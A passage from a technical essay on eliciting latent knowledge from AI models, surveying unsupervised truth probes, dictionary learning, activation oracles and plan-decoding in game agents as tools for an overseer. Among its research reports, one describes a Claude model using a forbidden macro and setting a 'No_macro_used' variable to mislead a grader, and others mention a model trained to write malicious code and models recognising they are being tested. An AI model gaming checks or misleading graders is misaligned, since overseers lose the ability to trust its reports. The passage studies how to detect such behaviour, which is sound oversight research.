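| Shed | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The activation's average is 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative". Once the researcher subtracts these averages, the activation has opposite signs in the two texts, and which text has the positive value depends only on the added word. A probe with a large weight on this activation has a low loss.

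In a more realistic experiment, each review came with "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, not the tone of the review. In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and deliberately giving the wrong topic for those about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, then gave the same wrong topic for new texts about companies, though Alice had not yet said anything about those texts. Other label-free methods mostly gave the right topic.

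A probe trained on labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues admit they can't be sure the label-free probes tracked Alice's opinion itself. In the film reviews, the probes would give the same results if they detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end.

A human simulator also has a low loss, because it too gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. On the night of the picture, a probe that reads the person's view gives 0.95 to "in the vault" and 0.05 to "not in the vault", so its loss is 0.0025, the same as for a probe that reads the truth. More elaborate logical checks would probably not help much, because people's beliefs are mostly consistent.

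The probe's result therefore depends on which feature is most prominent. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the direction along which the data vary most and doesn't use logic, yet Farquhar and colleagues found that its answers largely agreed with those of CCS. In the earlier two-direction example, with u = (2, 0) for the truth and v = (0, 3) for the person's conclusion, PCA would choose v if the two were uncorrelated, because v is longer. Without labels, the probe has no labelling errors to copy, but it may still detect the person's conclusion instead of the truth.

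### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ask for more than consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. It reads the model's output probabilities rather than its activations. The score of a set of labels y is

U = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labels) − (number of contradictions)

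where α sets the balance. If the labels follow a rule that the model recognises, such as "the arithmetic is correct", each is easy to predict from the rest. The penalty for contradictions stops the search from giving every example the same label.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, has the model label it in light of the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the new label if the score rises and sometimes even if it falls, though less and less often as the search goes on. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the finished labels:

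| Task | Trained on supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Telling facts from common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The supplied labels were correct answers for the first two tasks and one person's judgement for the third. The comparison with CCS is uneven because CCS trains only a linear probe. ICM did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing about good poetry leads a model to that rule.

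Later work weakens the case for ICM in particular. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) came close to its results with much simpler methods, such as giving the model its own answers as examples. When they ran the published ICM code on the task of choosing replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and someone without labels could not have known when to stop. They also suspect that the misconceptions dataset leaks answers, because the contradiction rule forces certain answers to share a label, so one obvious falsehood can determine the label for the whole group. A probe based on the same idea as ICM did about as well as CCS.

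In their results, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by about 10 percentage points with more than ten times as much training data, while most of the label-free methods did not improve. They also point out that label-free methods may fail when a false human belief is both consistent and prominent. Labels that all follow such a belief would predict one another very well.

### Three stress tests

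In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested label-free methods on datasets that lacked the properties that usually make the task easier. They also tested easy-to-hard probes, trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. In place of ICM, they used bootstrapping, which feeds the model's answers back to it and had given labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. The models were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

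The first tests used features more prominent than truth. Each maths problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the prompt included a claim that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This claim lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Odd punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. When the prompt asked whether news comments were sexually explicit, most methods still detected toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

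*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) had proposed fixing this by grouping similar activations and subtracting each group's average. In the "Banana" example this would leave zero everywhere, so the added word could no longer mislead the probe. But the method made no appreciable difference to the problem with the professor.

Real data is also often unbalanced, because thefts and attacks are rare. If the right answer is always "yes", every "yes" text is true, and subtracting their average removes the signal for truth along with the signal for the last word. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and PCA got much worse when all the maths solutions in the training set were correct. Surprisingly, both methods did as well as usual or better when all the solutions were incorrect.

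A more realistic dataset contained sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, the easy-to-hard probe was the only method to exceed an AUROC of 0.75, and it did so only on the larger model, where it reached 0.87. On the smaller model it reached 0.67. According to the team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the label-free methods did poorly even with balanced data, partly because they picked up features such as text length.

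Finally, some questions have no answer that the model could know. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgements. A good method should score the value judgements near the middle. They measured how much of the variation in the scores came from the maths. A share of 50% means a method is as confident about politics as about maths, and 100% is ideal. No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some ranked the maths solutions well. Bootstrapping ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

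The researchers tried combining many probes, in case one of them tracked the truth, and adding easy labels to label-free training. To combine probes, they took up to 256 random probes or PCA directions and weighted them by whether they agreed with the majority or by how well they did on the easy labels. To add easy labels, they trained a single probe on the CCS loss and the labels together. The gains were inconsistent. Combinations of PCA directions were the only methods to put factual correctness ahead of political leaning, but they did not do the same for explicitness and toxicity. With the larger model, every combination did worse on the unbalanced command data than the easy-to-hard probe alone.

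### Choosing a method

A few trusted labels are likely to work better than label-free training when the target is rare, because nearly all the unlabelled cases will be of one kind, or when an overseer can label cases very similar to the ones that matter. Label-free training makes more sense when people's labels are known to be bad, the questions are clear-cut, and the answers are roughly balanced. Even then, it works only if truth is the most prominent feature in the model's representations, which is hard to check without labels.

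For something like the SmartVault, combining labels on trusted cases with coherence across unlabelled ones looks most promising. The trusted cases fit the truth and the person's view equally well, while the unlabelled cases include some where the two differ. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues theoretically for such a mixture, in which coherence helps to choose among the many rules that fit the labels. But the person's view is coherent too, so the trusted cases must include some where that view differs from the truth, which experimenters can stage.

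A few staged disagreement cases may be enough to choose between candidate probes. Suppose label-free training has produced two, one that reads the truth with 90% accuracy and one that always gives the overseer's view. If the first probe's errors are independent, it has about a 99% chance of being right on at least three of five staged cases, while the second will be wrong on all five. Measuring accuracy within each cell of the four-cell test takes far more cases.

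A probe that has learned the wrong thing can still have a low loss. A clear sign of this is that its answer changes when somebody's opinion changes but the facts don't, as happened with Alice. To test for this in the vault, experimenters could leave the diamond where it is and change only what the camera shows. Another sign, which can be checked without labels, is that probes with different random starting weights all reach a low loss but give different answers. Accuracy on cases staged so that the overseer is wrong helps to identify what the probe has learned. A probe that has learned something irrelevant will be right about half the time, but one that tracks the overseer's view will almost always be wrong.

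## Searching for variables nobody thought to probe

In the theft with the glass copy, neither a state readout nor a truth probe would have revealed that the guard's radio was off unless somebody had thought of the radio. A search for variables nobody has listed has to start from the activations themselves. Researchers either break the activations into a large dictionary of features, which people then interpret, or train a language model to describe the activations in words.

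### Learning a dictionary

In a sparse autoencoder, an encoder works out how strongly each dictionary entry is active in a list of activations, x, and a decoder adds the active entries up to get an approximation of x:

x̂ = f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b

Each entry dᵢ is a direction of length 1, its strength fᵢ(x) is never negative, and b is a fixed offset. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖ + λ × (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

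The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the activations. The second penalizes every active feature, so most features stay at zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training uses no labels. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one thing the network represents.

In a large language model, nobody knows which entries a good dictionary should contain. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, therefore returned to board games, where the properties to look for are known. These are facts such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 64 squares × 12 kinds of piece = 768 of them, and Othello has 64 × 2 = 128. The team trained over 500 autoencoders on Othello-GPT and as many on a chess network of the same design, trained on 16 million human games. The larger dictionaries had 8,192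 entries for 512 activations.

Their coverage score measures whether single features match single properties. A feature counts as "on" when its strength passes some fraction of its maximum. Precision is how often the property holds when the feature is on, and recall is how often the feature is on when the property holds. The two combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Coverage is the F1 of the best feature for each property, averaged over all properties. Suppose a feature activates exactly when a knight on f3 stands in front of a castled king, which is the case 40% of the time that a knight is on f3. As a detector of a knight on f3, the feature has a precision of 1 because it never activates without one there, but its recall is 0.4, so its F1 is only 0.57.

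Narrow features like this count toward the board reconstruction score. The researchers used 1,000 games to find every feature with a precision of at least 95% for some property. In another 1,000 games, they marked a property as present whenever any of its features was on, and computed the F1 of the resulting board.

| Score | Dictionary, untrained network | Dictionary, trained network | Linear probe |
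|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess: reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello: coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello: reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Much of the board is in the dictionary, but it is scattered over many features that each capture only part of the information. The dictionaries also contained the "mine" and "yours" coding that the earliest Othello probes had missed, without anyone having to suggest it. This is an advantage over a probe whose labels divide the information in the wrong way.

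These scores overstate how well the method works as a search, though, because they are the best from a large collection of dictionaries. The researchers needed the true boards both to pick the best and to work out what each feature meant. On the usual measures, which don't need the true boards, dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 entries scored equally, but the larger ones did better on coverage and reconstruction. Someone studying a model of the real world would have only the usual measures.

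Results from language models are less direct because they mostly compare dictionaries with other search methods, not with trained probes. When Cywiński and colleagues took the most frequent guess over ten prompts, the top dictionary feature gave the right word for 10% of the secret-word models, and the logit lens did so for 25%. The logit lens has an advantage here because it outputs words and each secret was a single word. For the models that hid the user's gender, dictionary features were the best of the methods that read activations.

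### Describing activations in words

A person has to work out what thousands of dictionary entries mean. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) had a language model do the interpreting. They gave Llama 2 a prompt containing a placeholder and a request to summarise the message, then replaced the placeholder's activations with ones taken from another text. Without extra training, the model wrote a summary as if it had read a message there.

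They tested this on the text adventure TextWorld by having the model choose between two possible states of an object. It was right 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 labelled examples. Guessing would score 50%, and somebody still had to supply the two options. The model also tended to keep writing. Activations that contain only "Mount Everest" might produce "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". To find such additions, Chen and colleagues scored each word by

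P(word | activations inserted) − P(word | activations not inserted)

A low score suggests that the word came from the model's writing habits.

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of four language models to answer such questions about the originals. They used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions an assistant had received, yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?", and requests to predict the words just before or after the text that produced the activations.

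They then applied the oracles to models with planted secrets, which the oracles' training had not included. When users asked the Taboo models directly for their words, the oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. In another test, they trained models on six facts about each of 100 invented people and gave the oracle the activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. The oracles for the open models got about 14% of the facts right, up from 5% without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. The open models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so their activations may not have held the facts very robustly.

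Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles often guess wrongly without indicating uncertainty. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to train oracles to invent fewer details. The biggest overall gain came from new training questions. A separate model split a piece of the target model's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that the text of the first part didn't answer. The oracle had to answer them from the first part's activations. With this and other changes, the score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

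Bauer and colleagues also kept an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed. On the Taboo words, 46.6% of unfiltered answers were right. The filter kept 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those were right. Out of 1,000 cases, it would keep 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and discard about 280 right answers. When the researchers trained oracles further on narrow tasks, the oracles still did no better than simple linear probes. An overseer who already knows the question therefore has little reason to prefer an oracle to a probe.

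### Descriptions without a question

An oracle needs a question, even a vague one. A natural language autoencoder does not. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a Claude model together. One, the verbalizer, turns activations h into a text z, and the other, the reconstructor R, tries to recover the activations from the text alone. Training minimises

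‖h − R(z)‖²

They report the result as the share of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activations and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. They first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the visible text, which gave 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The method can turn up things nobody asked about. In one training episode, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro although the task forbade it, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. The decoded text presented the variable as a way to mislead a presumed grader, although the model's output contained no such reasoning.

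A substantial share of the claims in these descriptions are false, and that share stayed about the same throughout training. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the input, which anyone can read. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can directly check a description of what the activations encode, which is why it trains on reconstruction instead.

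### Words the model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, don't train a decoder at all. They measure what a set of activations tends to make the model say. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations at one token changes the final layer's activations at that token and later ones, and average the result over 1,000 texts:

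J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

The method multiplies a layer's activations by J and applies the model's normal output step, which gives a ranked list of words. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the activations unchanged. The averaging picks out words that the activations would generally prepare the model to output, even if it never outputs them in this text.

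For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

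They also found the middle step by a different method and split its representation in two. One part was a combination of up to 25 of these word directions and typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. The 28% fell to 6% when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the word directions. Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to a "global workspace", a term from neuroscience for information that many processes in the brain can use at once. They don't claim that this shows subjective experience.

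The list is useful to an overseer because it can reveal assessments that the model leaves unspoken. In a model that its developers had trained to write malicious code, the list contained "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests, it contained "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised it was being tested.

But a model can also use information that never appears in the list. In another experiment, the model continued passages whose lines were all about the same length, and it broke its own lines in roughly the right place. It must have represented the number of characters to do this. Yet no number appeared in the list, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties had no effect. When the prompt asked for the line length, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So an overseer who sees no sign of tampering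 in the list can't conclude that the model doesn't know of any. Asking about tampering may bring the information into the list, but the overseer then has to have thought of tampering already.

The list is also restricted to concepts that fit in one token, and it doesn't show how they relate to each other. "Diamond", "camera" and "gone" could mean that the diamond is gone, or that somebody in the room thinks it is. Steele and colleagues found with Anna's cup that a model can store a value in the same directions regardless of whose view it is.

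### Whether a search escapes the human simulator

Dictionary learning uses no labels, but a person names each feature by looking at examples that activate it. If those examples all come from ordinary nights at the SmartVault, when the truth matches what a person would think, they can't show which of the two the feature tracks.

The two may not even have separate features. In the earlier two-direction example, with u = (2, 0) for the truth and v = (0, 3) for the person's conclusion, a night when the diamond is safe and looks safe has activations (2, 3). Separate entries for the two directions would need strengths of 2 and 3, for a penalty of 5λ. A single entry that points along (2, 3) needs a strength of √13, or about 3.6, for a penalty of 3.6λ. If truth and appearance nearly always agree, the single entry is cheaper. On the night of the picture the activations are (−2, 3), and the best fit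 using this entry has strength

(−2 × 2 + 3 × 3) / √13 ≈ 1.4

The feature named "diamond in the vault" is at 38% of its usual strength, so it would probably count as on. If the training data included enough nights like this, the dictionary might instead gain an entry for "gone but looks safe", which is what the overseer needs.

Oracles have a more familiar problem, because people or other models decide which answers are correct in training. Researchers also worry about text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the input text from the activations and answers as any reader of that text would. In the vault example, an oracle that reconstructed the footage and described what it showed would be a human simulator. Bauer and colleagues' questions are a partial remedy, since the answers come from what the target model writes later, but training on them can't teach an oracle to report things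 that the target model never writes down.

The reconstruction objective doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose that truth and appearance vary independently in the two-direction example. A description that mentions only the appearance lets the reconstructor recover v but not u, so it explains

|v|² / (|u|² + |v|²) = 9/13 ≈ 69%

of the variance. This is within the range that real natural language autoencoders reach, and the description leaves out whether the diamond is still there. A better description would score higher, so training does push towards including the truth, but a respectable score doesn't show that it got there.

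Experimenters can test candidate features the same way they test probes, on staged nights when the overseer is wrong. Five such nights were enough to choose between two probes, but a search produces far more candidates. If 8,192 features each came on at random half the time, about 8,192 / 2⁵ = 256 of them would match the truth on all five nights by luck. With 20 nights, the expected number of lucky matches falls below 0.01.

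### The missing denominator

Even if every feature and description is accurate, the overseer also wants to know what the search missed. That is a question about recall:

recall = facts found / facts the model holds

On a board, researchers know both numbers. In a frontier model they know only the numerator. Suppose a search reports 120 facts and checks confirm 96 of them, so its precision is 80% in every row below:

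| Model | Facts found | Facts held | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello network, known total | 96 | 128 | 75% |
| Frontier model, if it holds 200 | 96 | 200 | 48% |
| Frontier model, if it holds 9,600 | 96 | 9,600 | 1% |

For Othello, the researcher can list the 32 properties the search missed and look for them. For the frontier model, the results look the same whether the search's recall is 48% or 1%.

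Even for Othello, the total number of properties depends on who lists them. Singh and colleagues gave their decision trees the latest move and the discs it flipped, as well as the contents of the squares. The move and the flipped discs add 64 + 64 = 128 properties. If the search had found none of these, its recall would fall from 75% to 38%.

The share of variance explained can't substitute for the missing total, because it doesn't count facts. Gurnee and colleagues found that a small part of a concept's representation accounted for most of its effect on the model's reasoning. The 20% to 40% of variance that a natural language autoencoder leaves unexplained could therefore include the model's representation of the missing diamond.

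Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An overseer could try the same with two search methods. If a dictionary finds 40 facts, a language decoder finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is

40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The two methods have found 46 different facts between them, and the estimate that they missed only four assumes that every fact is equally easy to find and that the methods succeed independently. These numbers would be the same even if the model held another 450 facts that neither method could express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions generally agreed well with dictionary features. This agreement makes the shared findings more credible, but it is little evidence about what both methods miss.

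Planting facts makes it possible to measure recall, at least for those facts, because the total is known. There were 600 facts about the 100 invented people, so a 14% success rate means the oracle recovered about 84, even with a direct question about each one. Recall could be higher or lower for something a model worked out itself, such as how a thief fooled a camera. An overseer who finds no sign of theft in a search like this should not be much reassured.

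## Decoding what an agent expects its actions to do

An overseer who searches a model for anything suspicious can't tell how much the search has missed. If the model is an agent, the overseer can ask the narrower question of what the model expects its next action to do.

### Four things a probe might read

Suppose a van is waiting outside the SmartVault's loading bay with a thief inside, and the agent that runs the vault is about to let it in. A probe could aim at any of these:

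| Target | What an accurate probe would report |
|---|---|
| Current state | The loading bay is shut, and there is a thief in the van |
| Next action | Open the loading bay |
| Planned sequence | Open the bay, dim the lights, shut the bay |
| Predicted result | The thief will swap the diamond for a glass copy, and the camera will show nothing unusual |

The overseer needs a probe for the last row, because even perfectly accurate probes for the other three might not show what will happen to the diamond, and the recording won't show it afterwards either.

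If s is the current state and a is an action, the rules of the world determine the next state:

s′ = T(s, a)

In a game, the researcher has a program for the transition function T, so decoding the state and the action is enough. The overseer of a vault has no such program. The agent has its own approximation, T̂, and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) requires decoding T̂(s, a), the result the agent expects from action a in state s, including for actions that it decides against.

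### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network receives one position and gives a probability for each legal move. They wanted to know whether it looks ahead internally or only recognises promising patterns.

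The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so it might store information about a future move on the square where the piece would land. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version did not. They then replaced the activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position in which the network was less likely to play the winning move. At layer 10, doing this on the landing square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square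 and the first move's landing square, the most influential one in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

A probe given the first move's landing square predicted the second move's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

Another experiment comes closer to finding a predicted result. Some of the network's attention heads follow the moves of a particular piece. A "rook head", for example, links squares that a rook could travel between. In puzzles with more moves to come, Jenner and colleagues stopped the matching heads from carrying information away from the second move's landing square. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to work out what the piece could do after it lands. But they didn't decode that result, and their probe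 reads only a move.

Their labels came from the best line of play in each puzzle. In puzzles that the network solves, this is presumably also the line that the network represents, so the experiment can't show what the probe would decode when the network's planned line is a mistake. The researchers also don't claim that the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override look-ahead in such a network. If so, even an accurate readout of the look-ahead might not predict the network's move.

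### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so planning ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game from rewards, with no built-in model of what its actions do.

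The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". They labeled the squares using what the agent did in the rest of the game. Each probe read only the 32 activations for one square in one of the agent's three layers, and it did far better than a probe given the same square of the visible board. The decoded directions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes became more accurate when the researchers gave the agent extra time to compute by making it stand still for its first five steps.

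To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one. They added the probe's "never" weights to squares on the short route and a direction's weights to the first square of the longer one. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the longer route.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
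| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The direction of a box is the nearest thing here to a predicted result, because it describes a change in the world and not just a movement of the agent. But the edits suggest that the agent uses it as a plan. If the agent had treated "this box will go the long way" as only a forecast of a worse outcome, it should have tried to avoid it, but it pushed the box the long way. The labels also cover only what the agent did, so the probe can't show what the agent expected from the pushes it rejected.

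### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for internal representations of a map and a plan in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model was given a text drawing of a grid with walls and a goal, reasoned in writing, and chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15.

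A nonlinear probe with a hidden layer identified the contents of about 75% of cells from activations just before the model started reasoning, and about 60% from those just after it finished. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe identified 39.1% of cells, compared with 75.7% for the nonlinear probe. The nonlinear probe still labelled several neighbouring cells as the agent or the goal, and it often missed walls.

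To read the plan, the researchers trained a small transformer on the activations for three tokens. It had to output the next ten actions at once, so that it couldn't use its earlier predictions to work out later ones. The best version predicted the next action correctly 66.49% of the time from activations after reasoning and 41.5% from those before, compared with 25% for random guessing. Accuracy fell steeply for longer sequences. The best score for predicting all of the first five actions correctly was 7.3%, from the activations before reasoning, and for the first seven it was 3.8%.

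Random guessing would get all five actions right only 0.1% of the time, and five independent predictions, each 41.5% accurate, would all be right 1.2% of the time. So the activations seem to contain something about the route, although part of the gain might come from agents often continuing in the same direction. The low score may also mean that the model had no definite plan. It chose each later action in a separate round of reasoning, with some randomness, so it may not have decided on its fifth action when the researchers recorded the activations for its first.

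The decoded map can help distinguish mistaken beliefs from poor choices. Of the actions that were wrong on the true grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid. Overall, however, the actions fitted the true grid better than the decoded one, so at least some of the errors in the map probably come from the probe rather than the model. The fit improved when the researchers accepted up to ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for an action to count as right.

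### The belief–action gap

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how well the same model's actions fit its beliefs. It analyses 3,194 decisions from 200 runs in which the agent had to fetch a key to get through a locked door on a 9 × 9 grid.

Their method combines two estimates. Probes for the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open give a probability for every possible state s. A second model, fitted to the agent's choices, gives each state a value g(s), which is higher for states that the agent seems to prefer. If the agent takes action a, its expected regret is how much value it loses compared with an agent that knew the state and always chose the best action:

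Δ = E[max g(T(s, b))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

Here E averages over the decoded probabilities, and max picks the best action b. The regret splits exactly into two parts, Δ = R + I, where

R = max E[g(T(s, b))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

I = E[max g(T(s, b))] − max E[g(T(s, b))]

R is the belief–action gap. It compares the action taken with the best single action for an agent that is unsure of the state. I is the value of perfect information, or how much the agent could gain by learning the state before choosing. Suppose the probes give a 60% chance that the agent is in a corridor and a 40% chance that it is by the door, and the next states have these invented values:

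| Action | If in the corridor | If by the door | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Right | 2 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Left (taken) | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The best single action is "right", so R = 3.6 − 1.0 = 2.6. An agent that knew where it was would go up in the corridor and right by the door, and average 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4. So I = 5.4 − 3.6 = 1.8, and Δ = 4.4.

Okcu and colleagues computed these quantities before and after the model's written reasoning. They repeated the calculation on the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right both times, and on 762 decisions in states that were not in the probes' training data. Entropy measures how spread out the decoded probabilities are.

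| Decisions | Expected regret, Δ | Belief–action gap, R | Value of perfect information, I | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, before reasoning | 0.681 | 0.467 | 0.214 | 1.494 |
| All, after reasoning | 0.582 | 0.268 | 0.314 | 2.085 |
| Probes right, before reasoning | 0.676 | 0.514 | 0.163 | 1.106 |
| Probes right, after reasoning | 0.554 | 0.288 | 0.266 | 1.811 |
| New states, before reasoning | 0.700 | 0.316 | 0.384 | 2.788 |
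| New states, after reasoning | 0.670 | 0.199 | 0.472 | 3.020 |

After the agent reasoned, its actions fitted the decoded beliefs better, but the beliefs had become vaguer. In new states, the probe's accuracy at finding the agent's exact position fell from 34.8% to 13.1% (chance is 2.6%). The probe's best guess was within one step of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after.

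The model may still have been able to work out its location after reasoning, since the drawing of the grid was still in its input and the probes read only the last three tokens before the action. At those tokens, the model may have needed only the action, much as the models that tracked objects in boxes collected only the information that the sentence required.

The values are the weaker part of the calculation. The fitted model predicted only 29.2% of the agent's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, with four actions to choose from. Because the values barely predict the agent's choices, R is weak evidence of whether those choices fit its preferences. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so part of the fall in R may come from a change in their scale.

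A more basic limitation for ELK is that T in these formulas is the true rule of the game. Okcu and colleagues decode what the agent believes about the present, then use T to calculate what each action would do. If the agent tried to walk through a wall because it wrongly expected the wall to give way, the calculation would count this as a failure to act on its beliefs, even though the agent was acting on a false belief about the result.

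They also asked the model directly about the results of actions, such as whether a given move would hit a wall. They don't report a separate accuracy for those answers, but in three cases where the agent walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. The model's changes of preferred action during reasoning also had little to do with corrected beliefs. Across 682 such changes, the correctness of its answers about its current state changed only 14 times.

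### What an edit proves about an agent

An accurate probe and a successful edit together were good evidence that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board. In GPT-OSS-20B, the edits mostly failed. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and copied activations from one to the other. Copying a single layer never changed the action in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once changed it, but only when the activations came from the grid tokens or the token just before the action.

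Okcu and colleagues edited the last 12 tokens of the reasoning. A probe at those tokens predicted how decided the model was with a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline given the length of the reasoning.

| Edit to the last 12 tokens | Switched to the intended action |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with the action | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
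| Replace a few directions with those from another case | 0% |
| Replace all the activations at the best layer | 20.8% |

Changing the text worked far better. When the researchers added a sentence that called the model's second choice the correct move, the model switched every time if it had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7. It still switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more.

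These failures don't rule out that the model uses the information the probes decode, because it can recover the grid from other tokens or from unedited layers. The probe in the second experiment also measured how decided the model was, not which action it favoured, so there was less reason to expect an edit there to determine the action. A failed edit is informative only if the same kind of edit can change a fact that the model certainly uses. Okcu and colleagues had no such comparison for this model.

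A very broad edit has the opposite problem. Copying every layer at the grid tokens is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so it confirms that the grid matters but doesn't identify which belief made the difference.

Even a narrow edit that works is harder to interpret in an agent. Othello-GPT's legal moves depend mainly on the board, while an agent's action depends on what it thinks is true, what it expects each action to do, and what it wants. An edit to any of these could change the action. One way to tell a prediction from a plan is to make the same edit under two opposite goals:

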